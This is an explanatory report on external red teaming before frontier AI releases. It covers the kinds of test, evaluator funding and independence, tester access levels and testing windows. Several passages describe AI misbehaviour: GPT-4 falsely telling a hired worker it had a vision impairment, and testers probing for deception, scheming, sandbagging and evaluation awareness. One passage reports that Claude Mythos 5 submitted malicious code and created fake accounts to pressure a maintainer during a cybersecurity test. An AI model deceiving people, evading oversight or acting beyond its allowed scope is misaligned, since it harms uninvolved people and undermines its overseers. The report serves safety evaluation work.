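# External red teaming in decisions to release frontier AI models

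## What external red teaming is and how it became part of model releases

In external red teaming, an AI company lets people from outside the company try to make its model, or the protections around the model, fail. The company can then fix the failures, or at least weigh them, before it decides whether to release the model to everyone, restrict it to certain users or uses, delay it, or hold it back. The testers may be academics, specialist firms, non-profit organisations, government institutes or unpaid volunteers. A few, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company for weeks or months but are not on its staff.

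External red teaming matters most for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, because nobody knows in advance everything such a model can do. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) find outside testers particularly useful where no reliable benchmark exists yet and the company has too little experience with a system to know what a good benchmark would measure.

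### From training to release

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In the second, the developer trains it further on human judgements of its answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. It also builds safeguards, which are measures meant to stop misuse or harm, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. Employees usually work with a new model before the public does, so a model can be in daily use inside a company before the release decision is made.

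Outside testers can come in at several points in this process, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the drawbacks of each. An early checkpoint without safeguards gives a first view of what the model can do, but it is awkward to use and behaves differently from the eventual product. Only the released product has every safeguard running, and by then the release decision has been made. Developers therefore tend to show testers several versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could listen and speak, from early March to late June of that year. They found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to. OpenAI used their recordings to build a check for this behaviour.

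### Three kinds of test, one word

Some testers attack a model's safeguards to find out whether a determined user can get the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak, and one that works on many different harmful requests with little or no change is called a universal jailbreak. In tests of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, for example, external testers found a category of requests that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but this means little unless they also state the number of attempts and how they scored them.

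Tests of dangerous capability measure how much help a model could give if its safeguards were absent or had failed. Refusals don't show this, so the developer may give testers a helpful-only model, which is trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a panel of experts who ran their own biology scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts scored how much the model would help a novice and an expert like themselves.

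The remaining kind looks for misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developer or user wants even though nobody is trying to misuse the model. The model may deceive people, work around oversight, or deliberately do badly on a test. Several outside organisations could read GPT-5's written reasoning, because some of this behaviour might not show up anywhere else. A complication specific to these tests is evaluation awareness, in which a model concludes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. Its good behaviour during the test may then be a poor guide to how it behaves in use.

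OpenAI recently began reserving the term "red teaming" for attacks on safeguards, and it calls other external testing third-party assessment. A year earlier, Ahmad and colleagues, also writing for OpenAI, had used the term for scientists' assessments of how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biology experiments. In a 2023 footnote to the GPT-4 document, OpenAI had already acknowledged that its use of the term differed from the usage in computer security, and promised clearer language, partly to avoid "false assurances".

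Press coverage has not distinguished between red teaming for harmful capabilities and red teaming for harmful outputs. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article, applies the term to a chemist exploring what GPT-4 could do with toxic compounds, a researcher looking for religious bias in Farsi, and a specialist in toxic language who tried hard to get the model to recommend conversion therapy. Official definitions are nearly as broad. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) counts eight mentions of red-teaming in the US executive order on AI of October 2023, which defined it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *What is Red Teaming?*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, uses the term for both harmful capabilities and harmful outputs.

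From here on, "external red teaming" is used in the broad sense, covering all three kinds of test whenever outsiders carry them out. The drawback is that a buyer or regulator learns very little from the statement "outside experts red-teamed this model", because it doesn't specify which kind of test they ran. Readers can't infer how much a model can reveal about pathogens from how well its filters held up against jailbreaks, or the reverse.

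### What AI companies borrowed

The idea of red teaming came from the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The origin of the term is not quite settled, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military with the term and the Soviet Union with the colour. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, began using red teams to test the security of classified computer systems. In the 1990s, commercial "tiger teams" did similar work for other organisations, attacking a client's systems as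 a real intruder would and reporting the weaknesses.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made an early proposal to apply red teaming to AI, calling it "generally beneficial" but leaving open which lessons from its earlier history would carry over. The adversarial role did carry over, but Majumdar and colleagues argue that the habit of challenging a plan before anyone has carried it out was lost. Most AI companies bring in a red team to test something they have already built. This criticism is fair for AI development as a whole, but it has less force against testing for a release decision, which concerns a finished or nearly finished model. Still, testers who arrive at that stage will seldom get to ask whether the company should have built the model.

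### DALL-E 2 and GPT-4

OpenAI dates its use of external red teaming for frontier releases to DALL-E 2, the 2022 version of its image generator. That February, before the release, the company invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws. One of their main suggestions was to let only trusted users in at first, and OpenAI agreed. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), about 400 people could use the system at the start, all for non-commercial purposes. They were employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and creative workers. By mid-May they had made over 3 million images, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced that the company would admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. OpenAI had handled its text generator GPT-3 differently, letting vetted businesses build products on it while scholars were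 still probing it for bias.

GPT-4 made external red teaming famous. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. The system card reports more than 50 experts and the Frontier Model Forum's account reports 41, but neither explains the difference. Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of them and reported that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of the interviewees earned about $100 an hour. If those figures held for 50 people, the experts worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total and earned at most about $200,000.

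The testers had early versions of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards and, later, versions with safeguards still under development. Testers who looked at weapons compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But its answers were often vague or wrong, especially the longer ones. Security specialists found that it could explain some flaws in computer code but did poorly at turning them into working attacks.

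The published accounts of GPT-4's chemistry testing are hard to reconcile. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told the Financial Times that he had got GPT-4 to propose a compound that might work as a chemical weapon. OpenAI's document says that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. The accounts may differ because suggesting a compound is not the same as engineering one, or because White had connected extra tools to the model. Someone who read only OpenAI's account would not know about the discrepancy.

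The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers, gather resources and avoid being shut down. In these preliminary experiments, it could not. In one task that became well known, the model had to get a hired worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not train the model further for the task. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement of the launched model would need both the final version and this further training.

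In response to this testing, OpenAI added prompts from the testers to its training data, trained the model to refuse more kinds of request, and added classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to its monitoring. The launched GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. That figure reflects the company's whole safety effort, and how much the external testers contributed to it is unknown. Lauren Kahn, who tested military uses, and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over the months, but Roya Pakzad, the researcher who tested in Farsi, still found overt stereotypes in later versions.

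OpenAI had also asked expert forecasters how releasing GPT-4 might speed up competition between AI developers, and they predicted that delaying it a further six months would reduce that effect. The company launched the model in March 2023 without that extra delay, after what it describes as six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration. Outside advice had altered the terms of DALL-E 2's release, whereas the visible changes with GPT-4 were to the model and its monitoring.

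### The commitments of 2023

Other companies were doing similar work by then. Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts. It taught them to jailbreak its models and gave them an interface without the usual monitoring.

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, publicly accepted the US government's voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised internal and external red teaming for all major public releases within scope, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, tool use, self-replication, and social harms such as bias. They also agreed to publish reports that included the results of adversarial testing. Most of them already had in-house red teams, but KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*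 reported that they had never before all agreed to let outsiders test their systems before release.

The promise covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so it excluded GPT-4. It set no minimum for the number of testers, their hours or their access, and no rule for what a company should do about a bad result. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the promise did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The October executive order went further and required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results with the federal government, but that order is no longer in force, as Gillespie and colleagues point out.

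In the same year, OpenAI replaced one-off searches for red teamers before each launch with a standing network of paid experts. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and some might give as little as five hours a year.

### The surrounding documents and the order of work

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards before the developer may proceed. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework and supplements the required evaluations with outside tests.

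An audit independently checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and ends in a formal conclusion. Red teaming needs no such standard and can end in a list of failures, which is one reason OpenAI described its red teaming network as a complement to third-party audits.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The public often learns what outside testers found from the developer's summary in the system card.

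Ahmad and colleagues describe a red-teaming campaign that begins with the choice of testers and ends with turning their findings into repeatable tests. With the release decision and publication added, the order of work is:

1. Choose the question to test and the people to test it.
2. Give them access to a suitable version of the model, and enough time.
3. Run the tests and score the results.
4. Fix what can be fixed, and test again.
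5. Weigh what remains and decide whether to release, restrict, delay or hold back the model.
6. Publish the findings without the details that would help an attacker.

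## Choosing the question to test and the people to test it

A company that plans outside tests usually starts with a worry, for example that a novice will use its model to plan a biological attack. That worry is too vague to test, because it leaves open how much help would count and whether the safeguards are working. Ahmad and colleagues suggest giving each area of testing its own questions or starting hypotheses: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In the natural sciences, they ask where a model changes the speed, accuracy, efficiency or cost of dangerous work, or the expertise it takes. Expertise matters most for the novice, because the lack of it is the current obstacle.

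### From a worry to a claim

A testable version of the question must specify the attacker, the baseline and whether the safeguards are on. Here the attacker is a motivated person with no laboratory training, and the baseline is what that person could do with a search engine and textbooks. The safeguards are off, on the assumption that someone will eventually get past them. The company wants to be able to claim that, even without safeguards, its model doesn't bring such a person materially closer to carrying out an attack.

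An expert could refute this claim by working through a realistic scenario and getting correct, specific help at the points where novices usually fail. The tester needs practical laboratory experience and enough skill with language models to get the best answers from the model. Laboratory experience matters because an answer can read well and still fail in the lab. Someone also has to define "materially" before the test, because a company that waits for the results can call almost any help immaterial.

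The same worry leads to other claims, and the biologist who can judge the first may be of little use for the rest.

| What the company would like to claim | What would refute it | Who could find that out |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards, the model gives a novice no material help beyond existing sources | Correct, specific help at the steps where novices usually fail | Biologists with laboratory experience, using a helpful-only model |
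| Novices who have the model do no better than novices who don't | A clear advantage for the group with the model on harmless stand-in tasks | Researchers who run experiments with human participants |
| With safeguards on, a determined user can't get such help | A jailbreak that produces it, confirmed by a biologist | Jailbreak specialists working with a biologist |
| The company notices misuse and bans the account in time | Several days of misuse without any response | Testers with ordinary accounts on the finished product |

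The developer's staff usually choose the first areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know where the model has improved. They also consider past problems with the company's content rules and how people are likely to use the model. The danger is that outsiders will test only what insiders already thought of. Ahmad and colleagues want outside testers to help reshape the questions, and OpenAI often gives them open-ended instructions for exploratory work. A campaign limited to claims written in advance could easily have missed GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices.

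Some claims are too expensive for outsiders to test. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train them further to make them highly capable in biology or cyberattacks. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could run that experiment. OpenAI ran it and had outside assessors criticise the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the experiment in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such a review can expose a badly designed experiment, but the reviewers still rely on the company's data.

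### Kinds of outside tester

The right mix of individual experts depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, it cared more about misleading pictures and how the model portrayed different groups of people. Ahmad and colleagues would also vary testers' education, age, gender, location and languages. Language matters because a panel that spoke only English would not have found the stereotypes that Roya Pakzad found in GPT-4's Farsi answers. Experts who work on a model for only a few days, as GPT-4's did, can't build much testing software.

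OpenAI made more structured use of such people in its expert probing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, in which experts tried out their own biology scenarios. The aim was to challenge the company's existing claims about "novice uplift", meaning how far the model could move a motivated novice towards competent work. In surveys, the experts reported where the model gave substantial help with a particular step and where it only summarised. OpenAI included the results in its overall deployment assessment for both models. The method catches things that a fixed set of questions would miss, but it relies on experts to guess what a novice could do. An expert knows what to ask and notices when an answer is wrong, so a panel may well overrate the help a novice would get.

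Specialist organisations bring their own tests and can repeat them on different companies' models. METR, a non-profit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents. One of its best-known measurements, the time horizon, estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. SecureBio works on biological risks and has a benchmark of practical virology knowledge, and Irregular tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Each covers a narrow field, so a company with several concerns will need more than one.

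Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and don't need a developer's fee to pay their staff. That makes them a natural choice for the most sensitive questions, if the developer gives them access to the model.

Public competitions and bug bounties, which pay for each reported flaw, attract people no company would have thought to hire. They are good at showing that a safeguard can fail. A lack of reported failures is weaker evidence that it works, because participants choose where to look and may decide that the prize isn't worth their time. Competitions and bounties are also a poor way to measure dangerous capability, since a company can hardly give the public a helpful-only model.

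Contractors can supply many testers quickly and work through a long list of known problems by a deadline. They are probably the least likely to tell a client that it has asked the wrong question, because the client decides whether to hire them again.

### Who pays and who chooses

Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among the purposes of external red teaming and expect it to reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". It can do so only if the testers have no such conflicts themselves. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors cash, free or subsidised use of its models, or both. Some assessors decline, and compensation never depends on the result.

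That rule removes the most direct incentive, but a tester may still hope to be hired for the next model, and the developer usually chooses who tests it. OpenAI's contracts give it further influence over assessors by requiring its written approval before they publish work based on unreleased models.

Apollo Research and METR take opposite approaches to payment from AI companies. Apollo argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in other industries, and says it generally asks clients for the market rate. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company, such as shares, take no part in evaluating it. METR is funded mainly by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies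 and doesn't allow donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units of text by which companies measure and charge for the use of their models.

Apollo Research's approach makes the commercial relationship plain to everyone but leaves it dependent on clients. METR can withstand the loss of a client but depends on access, without which it would have little to evaluate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of several developers, acknowledges that the need for strong working relationships with companies influenced the exercise's design, including an option for participants to leave silently.

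### Anthropic and Accenture

The largest sums so far appear in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture, a global consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.

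Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and access to its programming tool Claude Code for tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was Claude Code's largest user by the time of the evaluation deal.

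A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Accenture may well meet these criteria on a narrow reading, since it is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner. But it also earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, and a damning report on Claude would hurt that business even if Accenture held no shares in Anthropic.

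Anthropic acknowledged in the September announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc, the company also said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that it would pay directly because neither existed yet.

### The case against METR

Two days before the Accenture announcement, the blogger Gyges (2026) attacked the choice of METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing unequivocally that it is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had that month named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies, and had compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors in banks.

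Gyges objects mainly to METR's social ties to employees of AI companies. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, as would a firm whose managers had a similar history with the client's managers.

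Part of Gyges's objection about money is that free tokens are worth cash, possibly millions of dollars. OpenAI's payment terms support this point, because they list free use of models as a form of compensation.

The main backers of Coefficient Giving, a major funder of non-profit work on AI, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and later a programme at RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everyone understood where the RAND money would end up, but admits having no proof.

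Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can oversee a company of thousands. Gyges's lowest-ranked objection is that METR has no authority. Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. This may be the hardest objection to answer, because METR can hire more people and keep those with close friends at Anthropic off the work, but it can't give itself legal powers.

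### What METR's record shows

METR's published work is the best reply to the charge of friendliness. In May 2026, four months before Gyges wrote, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic still gave a METR team employee-like access that autumn, which counts against the idea that critics would soon lose access.

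METR disagreed again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These are real disagreements that a captured evaluator would have had good reason to keep quiet about. A harder test of METR's independence will come if it reaches a conclusion that stands in the way of a major launch.

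Evaluators' control over the published text has varied more. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its unpaid evaluation, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

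An evaluator's social ties matter most when outsiders can't examine the evidence, because they then have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. Gyges's objection is stronger in that case. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes a similar point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control.

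### Pooled and government money

In a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund, and a body that none of them controlled would choose and pay the testers. A tester who upset one developer could then still get work from the fund. If each developer could still pick its own testers and send the fund the bill, little would change, because testers would still depend on developers for repeat business.

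Government money can serve the same purpose. METR already receives some from the UK's AI Security Institute and a little from a contract with the European AI Office, alongside grants from pooled charitable funds. This takes it some way towards the kind of funding Anthropic says it would prefer, though on a far smaller scale than the Accenture partnership. Changing the funder wouldn't resolve Gyges's other objections. The people who know how to evaluate frontier models come from a small field where many know one another, and public money wouldn't by itself give a tester the right to stay when the company wanted it to leave.

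Even without a common fund, a company that commissions tests can ask a body with no stake in the launch to pick the testers. Before any results arrive, the company can pay the testers in full and commit to a second contract whatever they find. It can also disclose any other business the testers have with it, including free tokens, next to their findings.

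## Giving testers enough access and time

After choosing testers, a company has to decide which version of the model to give them, how much to tell them about it, and how long they will have to test it. A biologist who gets only the public version of a chatbot will mostly learn about its refusals, however good their questions are.

### What a developer can hand over

The public interface is suitable for testing safeguards, because real attackers will face the same filters. It is a poor way to measure capability, partly because the model may refuse testers' requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limits on the number of requests may also leave testers with too few results for sound statistics.

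Before release, outside testers usually get black-box access, which means they can send the model requests and read its answers but can't look inside it. Black-box access can still go well beyond what the public gets. The developer can switch off the filters, supply a helpful-only model, or provide several checkpoints so that testers can see how an ability developed. It can also show testers the model's written reasoning, which helps them tell a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. OpenAI gives outside assessors production-ready models by default and offers deeper access, under stricter security, when an evaluation requires it.

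Some testers also want the developer to keep no record of their requests, since it could train later models on them. In a 2025 survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, OpenAI said it offers testing without records when asked but can't always do so for new models.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. Testers might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next piece of text, so they can calculate the chance of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear. They might also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. It matters most when customers will also be able to fine-tune the model.

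With white-box access, testers can read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They can also use gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. These methods let testers push the model directly towards a behaviour instead of trying to find a prompt that produces it, or check its internals for signs that it is lying. A developer can offer this access through an interface to its own servers, or at its offices. It doesn't have to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and risk a disastrous leak.

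Testers can benefit from information as well as access. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the UK and US government institutes how their safeguards are built and where they are known to be weak, so that the institutes could find further weaknesses. However, an attack found with such help is weaker evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do. Even a very small disclosure can be useful, such as the statement METR once obtained from OpenAI that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results.

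### The argument against relying on black-box tests

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who can only query a model can't examine it rigorously. Stephen Casper also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent. Charnock and colleagues cite the earlier paper for the point that nobody can sample more than a tiny part of what users might type. The results therefore depend heavily on how skilfully the testers prompt the model.

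If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who already knows to ask that question needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model to different behaviour, may respond only to one exact phrase, which no realistic number of guesses would find.

This argument applies to negative results, which deserve less trust when testers had only black-box access. A black-box tester who gets a working answer to a dangerous question has shown that the model can give one, without needing to see its activations.

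The benefit of white-box access to frontier models is less certain. Researchers have used it to find harmful behaviour that ordinary prompting had missed in openly available models. But in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried it on a closed model. They were therefore extrapolating, though reasonably, when they expected it to give the most accurate results.

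### Three access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues sort all this into three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Where they think it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning and filters that testers can switch off | Basic facts about training and internal tests, with more detail on safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
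| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' verdicts | Adds non-public settings and the methods behind internal tests | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines, and direct access to the filters | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

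The levels are meant to specify what counts as "appropriate" in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code allows three standards for what is appropriate, which Charnock and colleagues match to their levels: best practice (AL1), the state of the art (AL2) and more innovative methods (AL3). They treat AL1 as the minimum, partly by inference. The Code requires signatories to let outsiders study the model version with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning, after release. Because the risks of sharing these before release are about the same, Charnock and colleagues conclude that testers should probably have them then too.

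That reading is plausible, but the paper acknowledges that the Code leaves room for others. Its guidance on AL3 is also awkward for anyone commissioning tests, because it calls for AL3 access when a release really depends on the results, yet describes that level of access as beyond the current state of the art.

They think companies can clearly provide AL2, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. Developers have also at times offered outsiders fine-tuning, log-probabilities and some control over sampling. The access that companies described to the Future of Life Institute in 2025 was more limited. At most, OpenAI reported giving testers a helpful-only model and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI reported switching off filters, both of which fall within AL1. xAI had commissioned no outside tests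 of dangerous capabilities before release.

### Security and cost

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit testers' access. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, such as its size. A leaked report on how to get past a filter would help attackers, and a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

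Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of these risks with methods that other industries already use: accounts that expire, access limited to what the job needs, logs of who opened which file, and a supervised room that sensitive documents don't leave. These measures are good at stopping careless or dishonest people but less effective against a model that misbehaves during the test.

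In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed, and AISI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring. A confidentiality agreement would not have prevented these actions, so a company sending a capable agent out for testing should check the tester's computing environment, even if the tester will never see the model's internals.

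Deeper access also takes up the company's staff time, often in the weeks before a launch, when staff have the least to spare. A single contact person and standard terms would reduce the burden. Deeper access might also reduce it, because log-probabilities let testers reach a firm result with fewer attempts. But the extra information won't help testers much if they have no time to read it.

### How long testers get

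Under the EU Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (miclchen), collects the testing periods that developers and testers had disclosed up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and Chen spot-checked it, so the system cards are a better source for exact figures. The last two rows of this selection come from METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

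| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | 7 days or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
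| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

None of these windows clearly reaches 20 business days. GPT-5's came closest. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the release but tested for only three of those weeks. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI was counting working days. The table may not be typical of the industry, because many developers never disclose how long their testers had. Testers may also work for only part of a window. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for a week, which included at least two or three days of red teaming.

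In one to three weeks, testers can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, build software around the model to get its best performance, or repeat runs that went wrong. An experiment comparing novices with and without the model would also be hard to fit into that time, unless the researchers had recruited and trained participants in advance.

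Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Declining was more useful to readers than a confident assessment based on a few days' work would have been.

METR did reach a guarded conclusion about Claude Mythos 5 that June. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged it unlikely that Mythos 5 could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic. More testing time would have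 solved only part of this problem. Somebody also has to write harder tasks before the next model arrives, which is a reason to pay testers between launches.

When testers have little time, they rely more on the developer's own evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR used its own tests to supplement information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. That is a sensible use of ten days, but it gives the public less of an independent check than people would expect from an "external evaluation".

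### When the tested model isn't the released one

Giving testers more time usually means starting before the model is finished, so the version they test may differ from the one the public gets. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and are based on a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early" (METR, 2026). Anthropic released the model 47 days later, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

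How much it matters that testers used an early checkpoint depends on what they tested. Further training tends to make a model more capable, so testing an early checkpoint will probably underestimate the final model's dangerous abilities. Further training can also make the model refuse requests more or less often. If the company replaces its filters after testing, tests of the old filters provide little information about the product.

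For o3, OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. With both, testers can do the slow work on the early version and then repeat a short, fixed set of tests on the final one. If the schedule doesn't allow this, the developer can at least tell testers about any changes it made to the model after their testing. Readers should treat the results with more caution if the system card doesn't identify the exact version tested.

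### Government access to unreleased models

Government institutes have depended on developers' voluntary cooperation from the start. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading companies agreed to let it test their models before release. In December 2024, AISI and its US counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1.

Both institutes also had early access to o3 in 2025. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the US institute tested the model's abilities in cyberattacks and biology. The UK institute tested those areas as well as chemistry and the model's ability to act on its own, and saw an early version of the safeguards. By then, the UK institute had regular but brief access to Anthropic's models, as the table shows.

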